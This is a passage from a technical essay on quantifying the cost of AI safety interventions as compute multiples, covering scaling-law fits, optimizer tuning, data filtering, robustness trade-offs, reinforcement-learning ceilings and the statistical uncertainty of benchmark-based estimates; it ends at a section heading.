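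The conversion also assumes that new methods help the altered recipe as much as the baseline. If a developer's main advance in a given year is a way of learning from data that its safety filter removes, the gap will grow. The conversion further assumes that the developer improves at the average rate, which is estimated across many models. Experiments on small models suggest that some of the gains appear only at large scale. The published rate also depends on public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude models. If that error has grown over time, methods have improved faster than the published rate, and the true delays are shorter.

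A developer can convert index points into time instead of compute. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best ECI score rises by 16.6 points a year, so a two-point loss equals about six weeks of progress. Because that rate includes growth in training compute as well as other sources of progress, the six weeks measure how far the developer would fall behind the advancing frontier.

The rate of improvement differs between companies, however. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. METR thinks AI itself probably drove much of this acceleration, but has no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may instead be getting the same benefit from reasoning training that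 OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Whatever the cause, Anthropic would now need about half as much time to make up a two-point loss as it would have before October 2025.

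## Whether a multiple measured on small models holds on large ones

A developer usually wants to know an alignment tax before training a full-scale model, because measuring it at full scale would require training the model twice. Developers usually train small models with and without the intervention instead, and assume that the multiple they measure holds at full scale.

There is little direct evidence about that assumption. According to Canale, most studies that relate the alignment tax and similar quantities to model size use two to five sizes or mix different model families, and many stop at 70 billion parameters. The results are also mixed. Askell and colleagues' conversational prompt made small models worse at programming and large ones better. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often 17 aligned models refused sensitive questions than harmless ones, and found no significant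 relationship between that gap and model size, while the training recipe mattered more. But a higher refusal rate is not a loss of capability, and differences between the models' training recipes could hide a modest trend with size.

Research on training efficiency offers much more data, and it measures the same quantity with the opposite sign.

### Multiples that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. The researchers estimated this function for the transformer by training transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs, an older design, of up to 20.5 million.

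Reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times less. (An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI's newsletter discussed, gave 6.3 and 26.)

Most other improvements hardly changed the slope. A "retro" transformer without four newer components had an exponent of −0.089, and replacing the optimizer Adam with an older one also made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues call these improvements scale-invariant, which is reasonable when the total gain is in the thousands, but a tax of 1.2 is more sensitive to small differences in slope. A gap of 0.004 between the exponents multiplies the slowdown by about 1.8 over a millionfold rise in compute, according to the formula for unequal exponents.

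The gain from switching to the Chinchilla division of compute changed less predictably with scale. The earlier scaling law, from 2020, allocated too much compute to model size and too little to data. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting slowdown, which is about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². A researcher who ran experiments only between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would have concluded that the problem disappears with scale.

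The researchers extrapolate a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs at 2023 levels of compute. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla division of compute between parameters and data for 3.7, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold. The 3,360 figure depends on a long extrapolation, and changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves it to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but weak evidence of its size at 2023 levels.

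According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past algorithmic improvements lowered loss by more at larger amounts of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up compute and so looked for methods that suited large runs. Alignment interventions may not follow this pattern, because nobody has selected them for low taxes at large scale. If researchers keep the interventions with the lowest taxes in small experiments, some of those will have taxes that grow with scale.

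### The choice of reference recipe

A multiple also depends on the recipe used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The series' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, which amounts to no yearly progress.

An alignment tax can change with the baseline even if the intervention stays the same. Suppose an interpretable design has a slowdown of 1.2 compared with an ordinary transformer, but doesn't work with a mixture of experts, which is twice as efficient as the ordinary transformer. A developer who would otherwise train a mixture-of-experts model faces a slowdown of 2.4. Compared with an LSTM, the interpretable design would look like a large gain. The relevant baseline is the recipe the developer would otherwise use, so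 the developer has to measure the tax again when that recipe changes.

### How tuning changes both the multiple and its trend

Research on optimizers shows how easily poor tuning can distort a multiple. An optimizer is the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the parameters. AdamW is the standard optimizer for language models, and several newer ones were claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times faster.

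*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured each speedup by how much more training data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss.

Much of the speedup claimed for other optimizers over AdamW came from comparing them with poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, the best were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and this fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Using a fitted scaling law, they predict that Muon, one of the fastest optimizers on small models, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

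Wen and colleagues found that the speedups of the best optimizers fell with model size but rose with the amount of data per parameter, so a trend measured along one dimension may not hold along the other. They also found that loss curves can cross late in training, as the learning rate falls, so comparing unfinished runs can misidentify the better optimizer as well as misstate the size of its advantage.

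The decline with model size may not come from the optimizers themselves. In later work, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay (which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) as models grow. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the settings were held constant.

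Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), including some of the original researchers, preserved more of the gain in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* by keeping the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, the modified Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. So much of the decline seems to come from how researchers adjusted the training settings as models grew.

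Tuning can reverse the trend with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) studied a variant of Muon that reduces weight decay during training. With the same settings for both methods, the variant was worth 1.52 times more compute, but after separate tuning it was worth only 1.03 times more. As the models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, the difference in loss at the shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, because those settings suited the baseline worst at the smallest size. With both methods tuned, the difference grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. This upward trend is tentative because the models are tiny and the results for the two larger sizes rest on one run per setting.

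Poor tuning can also make an alignment tax appear to grow with scale. If a company uses its baseline's settings for the altered recipe, and they suit that recipe less well as models get larger, the measured tax will rise even if it would stay constant with proper tuning.

### Why data filters may behave differently in large models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better model recipes separately. They trained models using combinations of open recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not use loss on a fixed text because the training datasets differed. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvements in data had the same effect as 12.0 times more compute, and the improvements in model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more.

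Patel and Han think that the data improvements might matter less in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large one can learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. The figure for model recipes may understate their value because much of that research made very large training runs possible, which doesn't count as an efficiency gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

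Patel and Han support their argument about data with experiments by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026). *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of that sample. At low compute, models trained on the filtered versions did better. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough.

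The crossover came later for larger samples. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest training runs. If they are right, a quality filter has a compute-equivalent gain above 1 for any model that developers can train now, but below 1 for a large enough model trained on the same archive.

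A safety filter could follow the same pattern. In a small experiment with plenty of text, the developer can replace the discarded documents with others, so the tax is close to zero, and it may even be negative if the discarded documents were of poor quality. In a full-scale run that has used most of the available text, the developer has nothing to replace them with. To detect this in a small experiment, a researcher has to shrink the supply of text along with the model, as Mohri and colleagues did.

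In Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments, the slowdown on medicine also grew with model size, so a developer should measure the tax on neighbouring subjects at several model sizes to see whether it grows too.

### When two taxes multiply

Developers rarely use only one intervention. Suppose two interventions have slowdowns *s*₁ and *s*₂. With the first alone, the loss is *L*₁(*C*) = *L*(*C*/*s*₁). If the second wastes the same share of compute whether or not the first is present, the loss with both is

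*L*₁₂(*C*) = *L*₁(*C*/*s*₂) = *L*(*C*/(*s*₁*s*₂))

Two slowdowns of 1.2 give a combined slowdown of 1.44, provided that each multiple is constant over the range in question and the interventions do not interact.

The joint slowdown from two safety measures can depend on how they interact. Suppose each masks a sixth of the training tokens, so that the model doesn't learn to predict them and roughly a sixth of the training compute is wasted. Each measure alone has a slowdown of 1.2. If both mask the same tokens, the joint slowdown is still 1.2. If they mask tokens independently, 25/36 of the compute remains useful and the slowdown is 1.44. If they never mask the same token, only 4/6 remains useful and the slowdown is 1.5.

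Some alignment taxes add instead of multiplying. If two classifiers each use 20% of the original training compute to label the training data, the total is 1.4 times the original. The combined tax can also exceed the product of the separate taxes. An interpretable design that needs several times more text to reach a given loss would increase the tax from a filter wherever text is scarce.

Patel and Han's results are mostly consistent with compute multiples combining by multiplication. The sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variance in their benchmark scores. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute, so gains of 12.0x and 3.7x combine to about 44x. However, both effects were large, so their sum could explain most of the variance even if they interacted enough to matter for two taxes of 1.2x.

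Gundlach and colleagues found substantial overlap between improvements to the model itself. Multiplying the separate gains from the four newer transformer components gives 3.55, but when they removed all four at once, they measured a joint gain of only 1.33, or 2.7 when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. For all the changes since the LSTM, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it.

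An alignment intervention is also a single change to a recipe that developers tuned without it. Two interventions with multiples of 1.2 each might therefore have a combined multiple below 1.44, especially after retuning. The discount that Lifland and colleagues guessed for combining gains would give 1.2 × 1.2^0.6, or about 1.34, but nobody has established that the same discount applies to taxes. A developer can test how two interventions combine by training four small models: the baseline, one with each intervention, and one with both.

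### Reporting a trend

A developer should report the slowdown at several model sizes, with the baseline and the altered recipe both tuned at each one, and describe how it changes with size. Suppose the slowdown is 1.10 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 1.13 at 10²¹ and 1.16 at 10²². Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.027, so it would reach 1.29 at 10²⁶ if the trend continued. On a $100 million run, that is a tax of roughly $29 million, whereas the average of the three measurements, 1.13, would give $13 million. The developer should also report the uncertainty in the projection. If each measured slowdown had a standard error of 3%, the 95% range would run from about 1.04 to 1.6.

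A single multiple is enough when the curves are parallel over the range that matters. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a compute saving of 1.55 for Muon, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63. One number is adequate here because the paper finds almost identical exponents for the three optimizers it compares.

Before relying on a trend, the developer can fit it to the smaller models, predict the multiple for the largest model it can afford to train, and then train that model to check the prediction. In a similar check on tuning by Xin, a rule fitted to the two smallest sizes overestimated the best weight-decay setting for the third by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. This error increased the loss by about as much as the smallest difference between the two methods when both were tuned.

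## Losses that more training compute does not recover

Some losses have a finite compute slowdown but an infinite recovery multiple, because the altered recipe can't match the baseline's original performance at any budget. A developer who sees only the slowdown might wrongly think that more compute would fix the problem.

### When the floor rises

Suppose an intervention adds 0.02 to the irreducible loss and changes nothing else. Let *R* be the baseline's reducible loss at the current budget, and let the exponent be 0.15 as before. To regain the baseline's total loss, the altered recipe has to reduce its own reducible loss from *R* to *R* − 0.02. The two multiples are therefore

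*s* = ((*R* + 0.02)/*R*)^(1/0.15) and *r* = (*R*/(*R* − 0.02))^(1/0.15)

| Baseline's reducible loss | Training compute, relative to the first row | Compute slowdown | Recovery multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 1,500 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 150,000 | 9.4 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 70 million | 102 | none exists |

In the last row, the altered recipe would need a reducible loss of zero to match the baseline, which no finite amount of compute achieves. The slowdown is still finite, because a baseline trained with about a hundredth of the compute performs as badly as the altered recipe.

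As the second column shows, a developer at the first row would have to scale up training compute by a factor of 70 million before the loss became impossible to recover. A raised floor can therefore be permanent in principle and still matter little for years. If the intervention had raised the floor by 0.30 instead of 0.02, recovery would already be impossible in the first row.

Measurements at a single compute budget can't distinguish a raised loss floor from a sideways shift of the loss curve. In the first row, a sideways shift that caused the same gap of 0.02 would have a recovery multiple of 1.5 instead of 1.6. With a raised floor, the gap stays at 0.02 as compute grows, while with a sideways shift it shrinks to 0.014 after a tenfold increase in compute and to 0.007 after a thousandfold increase.

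### Withheld information and refused requests

A model can't learn a fact that is missing from its training data and doesn't follow from anything else in it. Suppose one token in 200 of the test text depends on such facts. The baseline would eventually predict these tokens with near certainty, but a model without the facts can give them a probability of 1 in 50 at best. The loss floor then rises by ln(50)/200, or about 0.02 nats per token.

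The developer wants a permanent loss on the forget domain, but a large slowdown does not prove that the loss is permanent. Token filtering produced a slowdown of over 7,000-fold on medicine, but the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as compute grew. On the retain domain, missing facts would be a lasting tax, which the developer could remove by putting the text back or by letting the model look the facts up when it answers.

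Refusals are a different problem because they can produce a recovery multiple that is finite but meaningless. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a tenth of the questions on a chemistry test with written answers. The baseline gets 80% right, and the refused questions are no harder than the rest, so the altered model scores 72%. On an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100% with an exponent of 0.5, this drop corresponds to a slowdown of 2.4.

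The developer could bring the score back to 80% by training the model until it answered 89% of the remaining questions correctly, which would take four times the compute. But the refused questions would still go unanswered, and if more training did make the model answer them, the intervention would have failed. It is clearer to report the share of refused questions separately and calculate the multiple from the questions the model attempts. The model does as well as the baseline on those, so the multiple is 1.

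### Robustness and accuracy

Two objectives can also conflict in principle, so that no model fully achieves both. The best-known argument of this kind concerns image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool by making slight changes to every pixel that people barely notice. Adversarial training defends against this by including attacked images in training, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

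*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task in which this loss is unavoidable. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature that indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features that are barely predictive individually, but their average indicates the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can make all the weak features point to the wrong class, but can't reverse the strong one.

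A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples is wrong on 1% of them. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of examples, so the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these. On the rest, it must follow the weak features against the strong one. When the attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like one of those misleading examples from the other class, so the classifier is right at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%.

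If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with ordinary error *δ* has an accuracy under attack of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). When *p* = 0.95, requiring 95% accuracy under attack therefore limits accuracy on ordinary examples to 95%, regardless of the amount of data or compute. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both.

The proof requires that the strong feature be imperfect and that the attacker be able to shift each weak feature by at least twice its average size. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images don't resemble this task. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, any two images they compared from different classes differed by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031. They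 found similar separation in three other datasets, after excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images from two of them. They also proved that if classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it from a limited set of examples. On CIFAR-10, a network with adversarial training correctly classified 99.8% of its ordinary training images but only 83.5% of new ones, while a normally trained network correctly classified 93.8% of new ones. Yang and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to the training methods. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to one robust training method for photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% on ordinary images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack.

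More recent work supports this explanation. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that weakening the attacks on training images near the boundary between classes improved ordinary accuracy and barely changed robustness, so part of the usual accuracy loss had added little robustness. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones, still found a loss. Where a score for exactly the same architecture was available, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the dataset and type of attack. The gap has narrowed over time. The loss in image classification is therefore probably not inevitable, but for now a developer can't count on recovering all of it.

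Some apparent ceilings come from the test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and used them to predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Their best model reached 74%, and they estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. People in a small study also scored about 90%, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a model's score below 100% on this test is not necessarily a loss.

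### Limits on data and time

Compute can't fully replace data. In the Chinchilla formula, a developer with a fixed supply of *D* tokens can make the model larger, but the loss never falls below *E* + *B*/*D*^*β*. If the data term, *B*/*D*^*β*, is 0.10 and *β* is 0.3, a safety filter that discards half of the text multiplies this term by 2^0.3, which raises the floor by about 0.02. The increase is the same as in the worked example above, but here the developer can reverse it by finding more text, or partly reverse it by training on the remaining text several times. A filter that discards only a tenth of the text raises the floor by about 0.003.

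The quality of the data matters as well as the quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic images and let the irreducible loss depend on image quality:

*E*′ = *E*(1 + *F*)^*κ*

*F* measures how far the synthetic images are from real ones, and *κ* is a fitted constant. With perfect synthetic images, *F* is zero and the floor returns to *E*. By analogy, an intervention that replaces good human text with worse synthetic text might raise a language model's floor even if the number of tokens stayed the same. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and found that some trained on carefully selected images resisted attacks better than others trained on far more images.

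A deadline can have the same effect as a shortage of data. If an intervention requires months of human judgements, the developer may have to release the model with less training than planned.

### A geometric account of the permanent part

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical way to separate the part of the tax that disappears in larger models from the part that remains. The theory treats safety as a direction in the space of a model's activations, so that moving the activations that way makes the model safer. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which performance on it improves fastest. Young defines the tax rate as

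*τ* = ‖*P*_*C* *v*‖²

where *v* is the safety direction, with length 1, and *P*_*C* projects it onto the space spanned by the capability directions. If safety is at right angles to every capability, *τ* is 0. If it lies entirely within their space, *τ* is 1. For a given size of change to the activations, the developer can get a fraction √(1 − *τ*) of the largest possible safety gain without affecting any capability. With a single capability at 60 degrees to safety, *τ* is 0.25 and this fraction is about 87%.

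The main result splits the rate into two parts:

*τ* ≈ *τ*₀ + *m*′/*d*

The first part, *τ*₀, comes from overlaps in the task itself. Young's example is that persuasive and manipulative writing may use the same skills. The second part comes from superposition. It depends on *d*, the number of activations per layer, and *m*′, the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because of superposition. With 100 such capabilities, the second part is 0.025 when *d* is 4,000 and 0.006 when *d* is 16,000. It does not shrink if *m*′ grows in proportion to *d*.

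Even when the second part shrinks, it shrinks slowly. If depth stays fixed and the parameter count grows with the square root of compute, making a model four times wider takes 256 times the compute.

Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model width. A tax that falls with width would come from superposition, and one that levels off would come from an overlap in the task itself. A tax that levels off may still be recoverable. If an intervention has a slowdown of 1.2 at every model size, its relative tax never falls, but 20% more compute makes up for it. Young's *τ*₀ is the part of the tax that doesn't shrink with size, which is different from a raised floor.

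The definition also loses the sign of the overlap, because it squares the projection. As a result, *τ* is 1 both when safety and a capability point in exactly the same direction and when they point in opposite directions. By the paper's equations, the two improve together in the first case, although Young describes it as the case where safety reduces capability the most. Safety reduces the capability one for one only in the second case, so a researcher would need the sign to predict a loss.

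The theory assumes that models represent safety and capabilities as linear directions, that alignment changes the activations only slightly, and that unrelated concepts overlap at random. Young acknowledges that real models learn more structured representations and that the analysis covers average behaviour, not deliberate attacks. The paper contains no experiments. Young shows that several earlier results fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, since many other theories would fit them too. The proposed plot is a useful test, but the split between the two parts is still a hypothesis.

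### Separating a ceiling from efficiency

A more practical test comes from research on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. They described each method by the S-curve used earlier for benchmark scores, rearranged as

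*S*(*C*) = *S*₀ + (*A* − *S*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

The score *S* is the share of held-out problems the model solves, and *C* counts only the compute used for reinforcement learning. *S*₀ is the model's starting score and the floor, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the halfway point and *B* is the exponent. A change that affects only *C*mid or *B* alters how efficiently the model trains, so extra compute can make up for any loss. If a change lowers *A*, no amount of extra compute can raise the score above the new ceiling.

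Suppose the baseline has *S*₀ = 0.20, *A* = 0.60, *B* = 1 and *C*mid = 4,000 GPU-hours. It scores 0.50 after 12,000 GPU-hours. Two alignment interventions each reduce that score to 0.47, one by raising *C*mid and the other by lowering *A*.

| | Less efficient (*C*mid = 5,778) | Lower ceiling (*A* = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown at 12,000 GPU-hours | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Recovery multiple at 12,000 GPU-hours | 1.44 | 1.67 |
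| Recovery multiple at 36,000 GPU-hours | 1.44 | none exists |

At 12,000 GPU-hours, the two interventions have identical scores and slowdowns. At 36,000, the baseline scores 0.56, which the second intervention can approach but never reach, however much compute is added. The developer has to fit both curves to learn whether more compute would recover its loss.

Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted performance ceiling of an ordinary recipe from 0.52 to 0.61 by switching the model's final layer to more precise arithmetic. Other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly affected efficiency. Allowing the model to write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, so the worse setting would have looked better in a short experiment.

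However, a ceiling depends on the whole recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the more precise arithmetic from ScaleRL, their best recipe, the ceiling hardly changed. An intervention that lowers one recipe's ceiling might likewise leave another's intact. The curve also applies only to a fixed model and dataset. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. More pretraining may therefore recover a loss that more reinforcement learning cannot.

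### Ceilings fitted over a short range

A fitted ceiling may also be an artefact of the chosen curve. Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 0.65. Their S-shaped curve, fitted to data up to 50,000 hours, predicted a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data predicted 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out the data before 5,000 hours. The S-curve was accurate here, but the recipe was stable and the test only doubled the compute. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL also suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on each fitted ceiling, which is half the difference between the two ceilings in the worked example.

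Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested more generally whether the S-curve's ceiling is reliable. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone and on a mixture of mathematics and programming. They fitted each run with both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute; the line has no ceiling. Over the first 200 training steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off in a way closer to the S-curve's prediction.

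The fitted ceilings were sometimes implausible. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the fitted S-curve had a ceiling of 100% and a halfway point at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times further than the data it was fitted to. For the mixed run on the same test, the ceiling was 38%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such values describe the shape of the curve over the fitted range and do not establish long-run limits. They also show mathematically, in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, that both curves closely approximate the same process over a short range, so a good fit is weak evidence that a ceiling exists.

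Before calling a loss permanent, a developer should train both recipes well beyond the range used for the fit and check whether the gap closes as predicted. If both have levelled off, the difference between their final scores is more informative than a multiple. METR lists a similar measure for AI agents, the score at which further spending adds little. If the altered recipe is still improving but hasn't caught up after four times the compute, the developer can report a recovery multiple greater than four, which is true whether or not a ceiling exists.

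## How uncertain a multiple from a small score difference is

Most of the benchmark-based multiples in earlier sections come from score differences of a few points, and many have no error bars. Differences that small can easily arise by chance. On a flat scaling curve, a modest error in the score becomes a large error in the multiple.

### From an error in points to an error in compute

Let *d* be the baseline's score minus the altered model's, in percentage points, and let *b* be the slope of the baseline's scaling curve, in points per tenfold increase in compute. Over a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve, the compute slowdown *s* satisfies

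log₁₀ *s* = *d*/*b*

If the researcher knows the slope exactly, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) follows directly:

SE(log₁₀ *s*) = SE(*d*)/*b*

A one-point error changes the multiple by a factor of 1.12 if the slope is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, but by 3.2 if the slope is 2. The slope varies a lot within one benchmark. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that on twelve benchmarks the negative logarithm of accuracy falls roughly as a power of training compute. Under that law, if random guessing scores zero on a test, the slope is about five times as large at 70% accuracy as at 95%.

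To find SE(*d*), Miller (2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from the much larger set its makers could have written. If answers are either right or wrong, a score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 questions and a score near 70%, that is about 1.45 percentage points.

Suppose the altered model scores one point below the baseline and the slope is 10, so the estimated slowdown is 10^0.1, or 1.26. If the two models answered separate samples of questions, their errors are independent and the difference has a standard error of 2.05 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 5. The slowdown could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.2, which means the intervention might be equivalent to doubling compute or to losing two-thirds of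 it.

The interval is symmetric for the logarithm but not for the multiple, so a researcher who repeats the experiment should average the logarithms. With this much noise and no true tax, the multiples would average about 1.12 instead of 1.

### Scoring both models on the same questions

Models tend to find the same questions hard. If both take the same test, an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

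SE(*d*) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*ρ* · SE_A · SE_B)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' scores, question by question. If *ρ* is 0.8, the standard error in the example falls from 2.05 points to 0.92, and the interval for the slowdown narrows to 0.8–1.9. The next table gives the results of the same one-point drop on curves of different slopes.

| Slope, points per tenfold compute | Estimated slowdown | 95% interval, separate questions | 95% interval, same questions (*ρ* = 0.8) |
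|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.7–1.8 | 0.9–1.4 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.5–3.2 | 0.8–1.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.25–10 | 0.7–3.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.03–320 | 0.4–25 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for a model and a lightly altered copy, but it is higher than usual. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the difference between two scores usually has about the same variance as one score alone. This implies a correlation near 0.5, which would give an interval of 0.65–2.4 in the example. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

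Randomness in the answers limits the correlation. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs of the *same* model would then have a correlation of only a third. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise, which Wang found is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be significant. Averaging over many answers lowers that to 2–4 points. With a slope of 10, the smallest detectable slowdown falls from 6.3 to between 1.6 and 2.5.

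Related questions increase the uncertainty, because they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The effect can be even larger for differences between models. Kotawala describes two models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, 6.6 points apart. If all questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for that raised the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

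### When the slope is uncertain too

The slope is itself an estimate. If its error is small and independent of the error in *d*, the combined standard error is approximately

SE(log₁₀ *s*) = (1/*b*) · √(SE(*d*)² + (*d*/*b*)² · SE(*b*)²)

The second term grows with the size of the drop. If the slope of 10 has a standard error of 2, the paired interval for a one-point drop barely changes. For an eight-point drop, where the estimated slowdown is 6.3, the interval widens from 4.2–9.5 to 2.7–14.5.

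The approximation fails if the slope could be zero. Suppose a researcher estimates the slope from two baselines whose compute differs by a factor of only 1.5, and their scores differ by 1.76 points with a standard error of 0.92. The slope is again 10, but its 95% interval now runs from −0.2 to 20.2. If the true slope is almost zero, even a one-point drop corresponds to an enormous amount of compute, so the data place no upper limit on the slowdown.

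Fieller's theorem, from the 1940s, gives the correct interval for a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that the interval is finite only if the denominator, here the slope, differs significantly from zero. Otherwise the data rule out only a limited range of values, or none. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) proves that the same interval can be found geometrically. With the slope on the horizontal axis and the drop on the vertical axis, an ellipse around the estimates represents their uncertainty. The interval contains the steepness of every line from the origin that passes through the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the slope is zero, that steepness has no limit.

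Drug researchers routinely use Fieller's theorem for much the same problem, estimating how potent a drug is compared with a standard one. Franz warns that any method that always returns finite limits can be badly overconfident. Publishing a multiple only when its interval is finite causes the same overconfidence. The practical remedy is to space the baselines further apart. If they differed tenfold in compute, the slope would have a standard error of about 2 even if the answers were uncorrelated.

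### How many questions a small tax needs

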